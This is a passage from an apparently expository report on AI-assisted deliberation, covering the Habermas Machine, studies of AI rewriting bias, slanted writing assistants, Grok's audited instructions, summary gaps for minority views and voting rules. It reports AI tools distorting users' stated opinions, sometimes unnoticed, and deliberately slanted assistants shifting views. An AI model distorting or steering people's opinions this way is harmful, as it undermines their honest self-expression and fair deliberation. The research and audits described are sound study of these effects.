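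The death penalty results are the closest to Ruth's case. Depending on the model, 11% to 23% of arguments in favour became posts that were classified as against. Only 0.3% to 2.2% of arguments against became posts classified as in favour. If Ruth and Omar both used such a tool to write up their views on punishment, it would be much more likely to reverse Ruth's position than Omar's.

These figures depend on the classifiers, which could score a warm tone as agreement. As a check, the researchers instructed Gemma to support conservative or liberal views to varying degrees, and the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the classifiers respond to political content, but not that they would give a faithful rewrite the same score as the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest repeating the work with human participants.

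### Whether writers correct the text

People could remove a slant by editing the AI's text, if they noticed it and cared enough. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with 1,501 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political proposal, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked the participant to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

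Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. On 100-point scales, AI help made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry.

Making both sides seem more extreme would lead people in a deliberation to think they were further apart than they are, even though it favors neither side. The effect on confidence may be worse for value revision. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. If Ruth has doubts about retribution, Omar needs to see them, and an AI that polishes her paragraph may remove them.

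The AI paragraphs may have expressed what people really thought. Writers preferred them to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better. But the AI made their political views seem more extreme, which most writers said they did not want. They may not have noticed the distortion, or they may have accepted it for the sake of clearer writing.

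In a further study with 8,798 readers, Röttger and colleagues found that AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted more.

### Suggestions that arrive while people think

An AI can influence people before they have decided what to say by suggesting their next sentence. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having people write about whether social media is good for society. Some worked with an assistant instructed to favour social media, others with one that criticised it, and a control group wrote alone. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) report in *Reactive Writers* that the slanted assistants changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards, often without their noticing.

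To find out how, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of those writing sessions and interviewed 19 new participants as they watched replays of their own sessions. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, which is when people stop to think. Several participants said they had stopped working out their own ideas and started judging whether they agreed with the AI's.

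Participants usually accepted a suggestion if it was not wrong. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the AI's critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Another denied any influence, pointing out that they had turned down some suggestions. But turning down a suggestion gave only limited protection against influence, because people who disagreed with one often wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on the topic the AI had raised.

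The logs show the same pattern. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the essay would mention it. Even in the sentences people wrote entirely by themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this could be because the writer's topic shaped the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. But the groups also differed in line with their assistants' slants. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than the control group, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

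This kind of influence is hard to object to at any single step. Harassment is a real problem with social media, so a writer who gives it weight is responding to a reason. But a different assistant would have led the writer to weigh other reasons. The result fails the fourth test of genuine revision, even though each reason might pass the first.

The experiment used an old model, GPT-3, that the researchers had deliberately slanted, so an ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker effect. The Habermas Machine avoids this effect in its first step, because participants write their opinions before they see any AI text. A tool that offered to complete their sentences would lose that advantage.

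### How a small bias can grow

Editing one post has a limited effect, but a platform might edit millions of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this by adding an AI to the Friedkin–Johnsen model of social influence. In their version $\lambda$ is the weight people keep on their first opinion (in the earlier formula it was the weight they gave to the group). The AI turns an opinion $x$ into

$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$$

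where $\nu$ is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and $m$ is how much of the original survives. If $m = 1$, the AI changes nothing.

Suppose that everyone has the same $\lambda$ and that each person influences others as much in total as others influence them. The average opinion $\bar x$ then changes from one round to the next according to

$$\bar x(t+1) = \lambda\,\bar x(0) + (1-\lambda)\big[m\,\bar x(t) + (1-m)\,\nu\big]$$

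Without the AI, the average stays where it began. With the AI, it settles at a value that another round would not change. Setting $\bar x(t+1)$ and $\bar x(t)$ both equal to that value, $\bar x$, and solving gives a total shift of

$$\bar x - \bar x(0) = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times (1-m)\big(\nu - \bar x(0)\big)$$

The part after the multiplication sign is the one-off bias, meaning the average shift if the AI edited everyone's first opinion once. The fraction is the factor by which the network amplifies this bias.

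For example, suppose people keep a weight of 0.3 on their first opinion, and the AI preserves 0.8 of each opinion and pulls the rest towards 0.7. If the average starts at 0.5, the one-off bias is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The amplification factor is $0.7/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) \approx 1.59$, so the average ends up about 0.064 higher. The bias grows because people absorb part of the shift from the messages they read, then write new messages that the AI shifts again. It grows less when people are more stubborn, and if they kept a weight of more than about 0.44 on their first opinion, the final shift would be smaller than the one-off bias.

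The researchers also ran simulations on real connections between about 81,000 Twitter users, using shifts estimated from Gemma's rewrites. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That shift may still have been small if the one-off bias was very small.

This model describes social networks rather than assemblies. The people in it average what they hear without weighing reasons, and they exchange edited messages for many rounds, while an assembly might have only one or two. In the example above, the average would rise by 0.028 after the first round, which is less than the one-off bias.

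The proposal to draft a statement in layers for a thousand people raises a similar problem, because every view would pass through the AI three times. If each layer moved a position a fifth of the way towards 0.7, the original position would have a weight of only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ in the result. A thousand people who averaged 0.5 would get a final statement at about 0.6, without anyone having changed their mind. Nobody has measured whether the effect would compound like this.

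### One line in Grok's instructions

In the rewriting tests, the models introduced biases despite instructions to be faithful, but instructions can also create bias. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok gives readers background on other people's posts through a feature called "Explain this post". X publishes the feature's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature and test the effect of each guideline.

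The researchers gave Grok 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion. Grok wrote three background claims about each post in each of five rounds, for 1,170 claims in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most of the claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate that Grok's claims supported the anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than the abortion-rights posts (95% interval 9 to 38).

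They then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. One was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it increased the gap by about 20 points, and without it Grok showed no statistically significant slant.

That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone could read the instructions carefully and still not predict the effect. The slant was also the opposite of the one most models showed when rewriting posts about abortion. A convener who adds a sentence telling a mediator to be bold or to question conventional wisdom could therefore change the direction of its slant on subjects nobody was thinking about. The audit covers only one topic and 78 posts from 2016, so it can't show how often this happens.

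### What summaries leave out

Few officials will read a thousand opinions if they can read a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses a dataset called *DeliberationBank* to measure how well language models write such summaries. The researchers collected opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions, including tariffs and tipping, and had five models write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymakers. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to judge summaries from 18 language models.

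To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented people who said yes less well than the rest. On tariffs, the gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.6 points on the original five-point rating scale. That is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02.

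People can be wrong about whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used a program to identify rare opinions by their content. Fewer than 10% of people were in both this minority and the self-identified one, but the summaries also represented the rare opinions less well, by 0.03 to 0.04. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers drew groups of the same size at random.

Such a gap may be fair, since a one-page summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave things out and it is reasonable to start with what many people said. Some of the people who described themselves as in the minority had also written hesitant answers that are hard to represent, such as not being sure what tariffs would do. But the omissions matter more for value revision than their size suggests, because when a society accepts a grave wrong, the objection to it may come from one person in a hundred. A summary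 could describe the other 99 accurately and still leave that objection out.

An organiser would gain little by asking a second model to check the summary, because no general-purpose model's judgements had a correlation above 0.4 with people's ratings on any of the four measures. The specially trained judge averaged a higher correlation, about 0.48, but that is still too low to rely on for any one person's opinion. The reported gaps are averages from the same judge, so human readers need to confirm them.

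### AI agents in the group

If some members of a group sent AI delegates and others took part in person, the AI would be a participant and not only an editor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24, made up of humans and AI agents, play a simple game for 40 rounds. In each round, members worked in random pairs without knowing whether their partner was human. Both described the same abstract shape in writing, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time, groups tended to settle on a common way of describing the shape.

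| AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 of 24 | 8% higher |
| 8 of 24 | 23% lower |
| 12 of 24 | 15% lower |
| 18 of 24 | 4% higher |

Descriptions of the shape became very similar within both the group with 3 agents and the group with 18, but the two groups settled on different descriptions. With 3 agents, the group's final words included "rabbit" and "sit", because people had seen an animal in the shape. With 18, the group talked about triangles and squares. The six people in that group had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, but they reported agreeing with the final description less than people in the group with 3 agents did. Measuring only how similar the descriptions were would not have revealed this difference.

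The agents had two advantages. They began with similar descriptions because they all ran on the same model, and they changed those descriptions less than people did in the early rounds. Habermolt's agents also wrote similar opinions when they worked from notes alone. Delegates built on one model could therefore act like a bloc even if each was trying to represent a different user.

With up to 12 agents in the group, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought their partner was an AI, but with 18 this reluctance disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that people need to know which members are AI, because hiding it takes away a form of protection.

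The experiment is weak evidence about deliberation. The reported statistics imply only one group for each number of agents, so any given row of the table could reflect one unusual group. The game also rewarded people for matching their partners. Ruth isn't rewarded for matching Omar, and she probably cares more about punishment than about whether a shape looks like a rabbit.

### Whether people would do better

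Human facilitators also tilt discussions. They decide whom to call on, which remarks to write on the whiteboard and when to move on. In the Habermas Machine experiments, outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own opinion. A biased AI could therefore be fairer than the person it replaces. Comparing them properly would mean measuring the bias of both on the same set of opinions.

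A model that is less biased than a typical facilitator may still distort the overall result more, because it leans the same way at every table. Suppose that 100 facilitators, one per table, have independent biases centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average across all tables will typically be off by about $0.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$. A single model with a bias of 0.04 would shift the average by 0.04. Human facilitators lose this advantage if they share a political outlook, which they may do if organisers recruit them from the same few professions.

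Using several models would not restore it. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, and Röttger and colleagues found no case in which two of their three models significantly distorted a paragraph in opposite directions. Shared bias is also a problem for the fourth test of genuine revision. If two AI mediators lead similar groups to the same conclusion, they may both be fair, or they may share a bias. A discussion with a human mediator, or with no mediator, would make a better comparison.

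Defenders can also point to critique rounds, in which people correct the text. The low rate of editing in the study by Röttger and colleagues is discouraging, but the participants worked alone, and many liked how the AI made them sound. In a group, people whose side is weakened by a slanted statement have a reason to complain, as minorities probably did in the Habermas Machine's critique rounds. But people can only correct what they notice, so a slant that everyone liked would survive.

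The best argument for AI on this point is that researchers can measure its bias. They can have it explain the same 78 posts five times with one instruction removed, which they couldn't ask of a human facilitator. The Grok audit found a slant and traced it to a single line that X could delete. That depended on X having published Grok's instructions, so a convener who keeps an AI mediator's instructions secret gives up much of this advantage.

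### Which safeguards researchers have tested

The safeguards that cost least have done worst so far.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to preserve meaning | Bias remained in the tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues. A longer instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce apparent extremity in those by Röttger and colleagues. |
| Warning writers that AI may distort their views | No reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it to their own |
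| Giving the model a full paragraph instead of a rating or bullet points | Average distortion fell by roughly half, but did not disappear |
| Choosing among drafts with a reward model trained to avoid distortion | Distortion fell, but writers liked the text less |
| Removing the guideline responsible | Grok's slant on abortion was no longer statistically significant |

The Habermas Machine uses a reward model to choose the drafts it predicts people will prefer. If people tend to prefer more distorted text, this could make distortion worse. A designer could choose drafts for faithfulness as well as appeal, but would have to accept that people endorse the drafts less.

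None of these tests involved a group that was deliberating. A convener could check a mediator before an assembly by giving it pairs of mirrored inputs. One set of opinions might come from a past discussion of prisons. In the other, writers would turn each supporter of longer sentences into an equally firm opponent, and each opponent into a supporter. An even-handed mediator should produce statements that mirror each other too. If human readers place the two statements at $p$ and $p'$ on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), the mediator's lean is

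$$\frac{p + p'}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

If this figure varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the convener would need about $(2.8 \times 0.1/0.04)^2 = 49$ pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average lean of 0.04. Generating the statements would take minutes, but writing fair mirror images would take longer because the arguments for and against long prison sentences differ in kind. Like the Habermas Machine's bias test, this test would not detect arguments missing from a balanced-looking statement, so people from each side would also have to read the statements and list what was left out.

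## Who sets the tool's aims and who has the last word

Even if a mediator showed no lean in the mirror-image test on prisons, whoever ran it would still have chosen the question, the participants, how the model writes its drafts, and the aggregation rule, which turns several people's rankings or scores into one choice. Any of these can change the result.

Most of the questions behind the early Habermas Machine were about policies, such as "Should we reduce the number of people in prison?", rather than values, such as "What do we owe someone who has done serious harm?" This was because the 152 examples that Bakker and colleagues wrote for the question-generating model were mostly about what "we" or the government should do. Screening out questions likely to provoke extremist comments was a sensible precaution in a paid online study, but in a slave-owning society the same filter might have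 removed a question about abolition.

### Three rules and three winners

Suppose that five people discuss punishment, three who think like Ruth and two who think like Omar. A mediator offers them three statements:

- A: Criminals deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did.
- B: Sentences should be proportionate, but no longer than public safety requires.
- C: Prisons should be safe and decently run.

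Each person scores each statement out of 10.

| Statement | Each of the three | Each of the two | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 29 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Under pairwise majority voting A wins, because three of the five prefer it to B and the same three prefer it to C. The Habermas Machine's Schulze method always picks a statement that beats every other, if there is one. If there is none because the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest victory, as *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) explains. B wins if the group picks the statement with the highest total, and C wins if the group picks the statement that leaves its unhappiest member least unhappy.

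So the same five people, with the same opinions and drafts, could publicly say that they believe in retribution, say that they believe in a limited version of it, or say nothing about it.

Majority voting uses only the order of people's preferences. The two who gave A a 1 would also have lost if they had given it a 3. The rule is based on the assumption that every person's preference between two texts should count equally, however strong it is, so nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

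Adding scores assumes that an 8 from Ruth means the same as an 8 from Omar, and that one person's satisfaction can make up for another's dissatisfaction. Tessler and colleagues call comparing scores between people questionable, and warn that doing so may reward those who overstate their views. If one of the three had given B a 3 instead of a 7, B's total would have fallen to 25 and A would have won.

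The worst-off rule follows the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how the worst-off person fares under them. It assumes that no benefit to others can justify leaving someone far behind. But it can favour a text that has little content. C wins even though nobody scored it above 5 and it doesn't address what punishment is for.

Bakker and colleagues treat the last two rules as the ends of a single family. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s score for a statement, the group's score is

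$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the lowest score. (At $\alpha = 1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean.) In the example, B wins until $\alpha$ is just above 4, and then C overtakes it. A designer who set $\alpha$ to 5 instead of 3 would have changed the group's statement, and few participants could say what the difference between 3 and 5 meant.

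Bakker and colleagues compared such rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in people's average or lowest ratings, possibly because the drafts in the study resembled one another more than A, B and C do. The result is reassuring about their system, but less so about a question of values on which the honest options differ widely.

Designers seldom discuss their choice of method for combining people's values. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), most attempts to combine values in AI add up preferences or take a majority vote. *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) finds that standard ways of combining rankings, including the Schulze method, often fail to produce the most egalitarian result.

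The choice of participants matters as much. If someone like Omar had replaced one of the three, C would have beaten both A and B by three votes to two, although B would still have had the highest total.

### Near-copies and missing drafts

A model that writes many drafts for each vote will write some that are nearly the same, and under certain voting rules these near-copies can change who wins. Under the Borda count, A wins the example with 6 points, against 5 for B and 4 for C. If the model adds a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, there are four statements and a first place is worth three points. B then beats A by 10 points to 9, even though everyone still ranks A, B and C in the same order as before.

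The Schulze method still picks A, because A beats every other statement by three votes to two however many copies of B the model writes. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) presents the method as a small modification of an older rule that a faction could exploit by nominating many similar options, known as clones. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives the formal condition that if a clone wins, one of the remaining clones must still win after one clone is removed.

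The guarantee is weaker when a model predicts the rankings than in a real election. Two drafts count as clones only if everyone ranks them next to each other, and a prediction error may put another draft between them.

It also can't elect a statement that isn't among the drafts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for varying the drafts beyond excluding exact duplicates. If every draft had been a version of A or B, C could not have won under any voting rule.

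### Who makes these choices now

In the Habermas Machine experiments, Google DeepMind's researchers made all of these choices, as experimenters must. In a public process, a government would usually choose the question and the participants, and a laboratory or software firm would make the other choices. Platforms make such choices too. For example, X wrote the line in Grok's instructions that slanted its notes on abortion.

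Weinberg argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, May 2026) that public bodies are badly placed to oversee the AI tools they buy for deliberation. They have few technical staff, so they write loose specifications, which vendors interpret as they like. The contracts contain accountability clauses that nobody can enforce, and the buyers often waive or barely use their right to audit the algorithm. Election technology has international monitoring norms, but AI in deliberation has no established standard or certification.

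A few laboratories and civic technology firms control most of the infrastructure for AI-assisted deliberation. They can change an algorithm or withdraw a product in the middle of a public process. Weinberg compares this to privatising the machinery of elections.

He gives no figures for how common these failures are, and some public bodies resist. Camden Council chose not to use its platform's vote predictions because the provider had not resolved the council's technical questions. But an organiser has to know enough to ask such questions.

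Weinberg would pay for expert staff, make real audits a condition of renewing contracts, and fund open-source platforms under public control. He would also ban any summarising tool that loses dissenting views more often than people do summarising unaided. Open code is useful, but it doesn't mean participants make the choices. Polis is open-source, for example, and its results still depend heavily on its conveners and default settings.

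### Letting participants choose the rules

Zaghouani, who proposed scoring statements on coverage, diversity and erasure as well as endorsement, suggests that participants help set the weights. Before the discussion, their representatives and the facilitators would sign a "deliberation constitution" with limits on how far each weight could vary and rules for when anyone could change it.

Once the five people in the example know the scores, the three have a reason to prefer majority voting and the two have a reason to prefer the worst-off rule. A vote on the rule would then in effect be a vote on punishment. Agreeing on the rule before any drafts exist makes it harder to pick a rule for its outcome, though people who expect to be in the majority can still guess which rule suits them. The group also needs a rule for making this choice, and someone has to choose that rule.

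An easier option is for a mediator that has already predicted everyone's scores to work out the winner under several rules and show the group where the results differ. If A won under all of them, the choice of rule would not matter. If A, B and C each won under one, the participants would learn that they had no single view for the tool to report, and they could go back to discussing punishment.

Tessler and colleagues would let people see and correct the predictions made about them. Small errors in these predictions can matter a great deal. Suppose the scores in the table were the reward model's predictions. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead for A over B means a 73% chance that the person actually prefers A. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the five people actually prefer A to B is only about 43%, but a simulated election that turned each prediction into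 a definite ranking would still record a win for A.

They suggest that the count could allow for this uncertainty, and that the system could ask people clarifying questions when it was unsure of their preferences. Prediction errors do limited damage in the Habermas Machine because they affect only which drafts people see, and people then vote on those drafts themselves. A larger system might skip that vote to save time. Showing people a prediction is also risky, since Ruth might accept a plausible account of what she thinks instead of working it out.

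### Tracing and contesting a clause

Zaghouani's May 2026 proposal goes furthest in letting people trace how their contributions were used. Each clause of a group statement would come with a confidence score and a list of the contributions that probably shaped it. Participants could ask what their own contributions had influenced, or why a particular clause was included.

The paper describes an invented discussion of urban transport with 200 participants, 12 of whom want better access for disabled people. The draft statement mentions "inclusive design". The system flags that the draft covers the 12 poorly, and one of them objects that the clause leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which was their main point. The system offers three new wordings, and the participant picks one. The system then scores the statement again and logs the change, and everybody votes on the final text.

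This would help more with the second test of genuine revision than any tool researchers have tried on real groups. It should catch losses like the one in the earlier example, where Ruth's point about victims' families became "community concerns."

It protects wording better than it protects minorities. For participants to force the group to reconsider a statement, Zaghouani suggests a threshold of 20% of those active. In the transport example that is 40 people, so the 12 could repair a clause but could not hold up a statement they rejected. (Facilitators could veto it for them, if they gave their reasons.)

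The test of influence, which rewrites a clause without one person's contribution, can also understate the influence of people who agree with each other. If 40 people made the same point, removing any one contribution would change almost nothing, and the system might tell all 40 that they had made little difference. Zaghouani also warns that detailed tracing could make people less candid on sensitive subjects.

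Nobody has tested the whole design. Zaghouani estimates that a 750-person trial comparing it with human facilitation and with AI mediation alone would cost $11,000 to $15,000, which is very little for a tool that governments might use.

Participants can also distort an AI-written consensus through what they submit. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* suggests that defences reduce this distortion but do not eliminate it.

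### Whether people use the power to say no

A right to reject a draft gives people little control if they hardly ever use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Studies have found it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis and other settings. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

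In the co-writing sessions that Bhat and colleagues studied, many participants treated the AI's suggestions as a template they could change later, which seems to have made them more willing to accept one. One participant said the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Ruth could accept group statement C for the same reason, since nothing in it contradicts her, even though it leaves out the value she came to discuss.

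Participants who used the Habermas Machine took an active part, writing critiques and mostly preferring the versions that incorporated them. They seldom complained of pressure, but they may have been under pressure without noticing it.

No known experiment has measured deference to AI drafts within a deliberation. Researchers could measure it by adding a claim that no participant had made to some group statements, and telling half the groups that a person had written the text. If fewer people objected when they thought the author was an AI, that would be deference. If hardly anyone objected in either case, the problem would be inattention, and a human mediator would not solve it. Weinberg proposes returning AI summaries to participants for correction before they reach officials, but this safeguard works only if people read the summaries critically.

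### Who stays away

People can also refuse to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 German adults. Each participant read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, such as summarising content or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans.

People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, by 0.30 points (about 15% of the typical spread in answers), and they expected the discussion to be worse, by 0.29 points (about 22% of the spread for that question). They objected to many of the uses that researchers find most promising, such as summarising and organising arguments and combining opinions. They minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking, although AI may be less reliable at it.

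The average effect is small, but it is concentrated among people who distrust AI. The estimates imply that someone two points less worried than average about AI's risks, and otherwise typical, would be almost equally willing to join whether AI or a human did the task (a gap of 0.04 points). Someone two points more worried than average would be 0.56 points less willing to join if AI did it. An assembly on how to govern AI could therefore lose many of AI's critics before it began, and even a perfectly fair mediator would then report only the views of those who remained.

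These answers were about hypothetical events, and experience may change people's minds. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which people rated automated moderation on Stanford's platform as highly as human moderation on several measures, but those people had already agreed to take part.

A statement of good intentions probably won't persuade sceptics to take part. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about AI ethics had little effect on trust in government AI projects. People's existing trust in government and their worries about privacy were better predictors of whether they trusted the projects.

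AI could also bring in people whom official language keeps out. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) reports on iDem, an EU project for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. One simplification replaced "life expectancy at birth" for "males" with how long babies "were expected to live" if "they were boys". The same tools could help someone turn a personal story into the kind of argument that officials take seriously, though the storyteller would have to check that the new version kept their point.

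### What authorities do with the results

A group that has checked every clause has the last word on its own text, but officials decide what to do with it. Weinberg describes a common complaint about public participation, that after citizens deliberate and make recommendations, the official response is "opaque or absent". It can be hard for outsiders to tell what effect the recommendations had, as the dispute over how much vTaiwan achieved shows. Weinberg suggests using AI, with independent auditors, to match recommendations against later laws and to publish how officials used or discarded them. This public record could embarrass a government that ignored its citizens, but it could not force the government to respond to them.

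Zaghouani would settle more of this in advance, with binding contracts on how officials may use the results, and considers the system inappropriate where participants have no real influence. For a pension law, real influence might mean a promised vote in parliament. Its meaning is less clear for a value, because no official can adopt a view of punishment, for example, on the public's behalf.

Officials and the public can take a group statement as evidence of what people believe, and when they do, the people who disagreed with it matter. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) is about "losers' consent", political scientists' term for whether people who did not get the outcome they wanted still accept it as legitimate. The system it describes supports decisions with participants' own recorded accounts of their experiences, so that people can hear why others disagreed. A minister who received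 only statement A would not know that two of the five people in the group had scored it 1 out of 10. The organisers could easily publish the scores next to the text.
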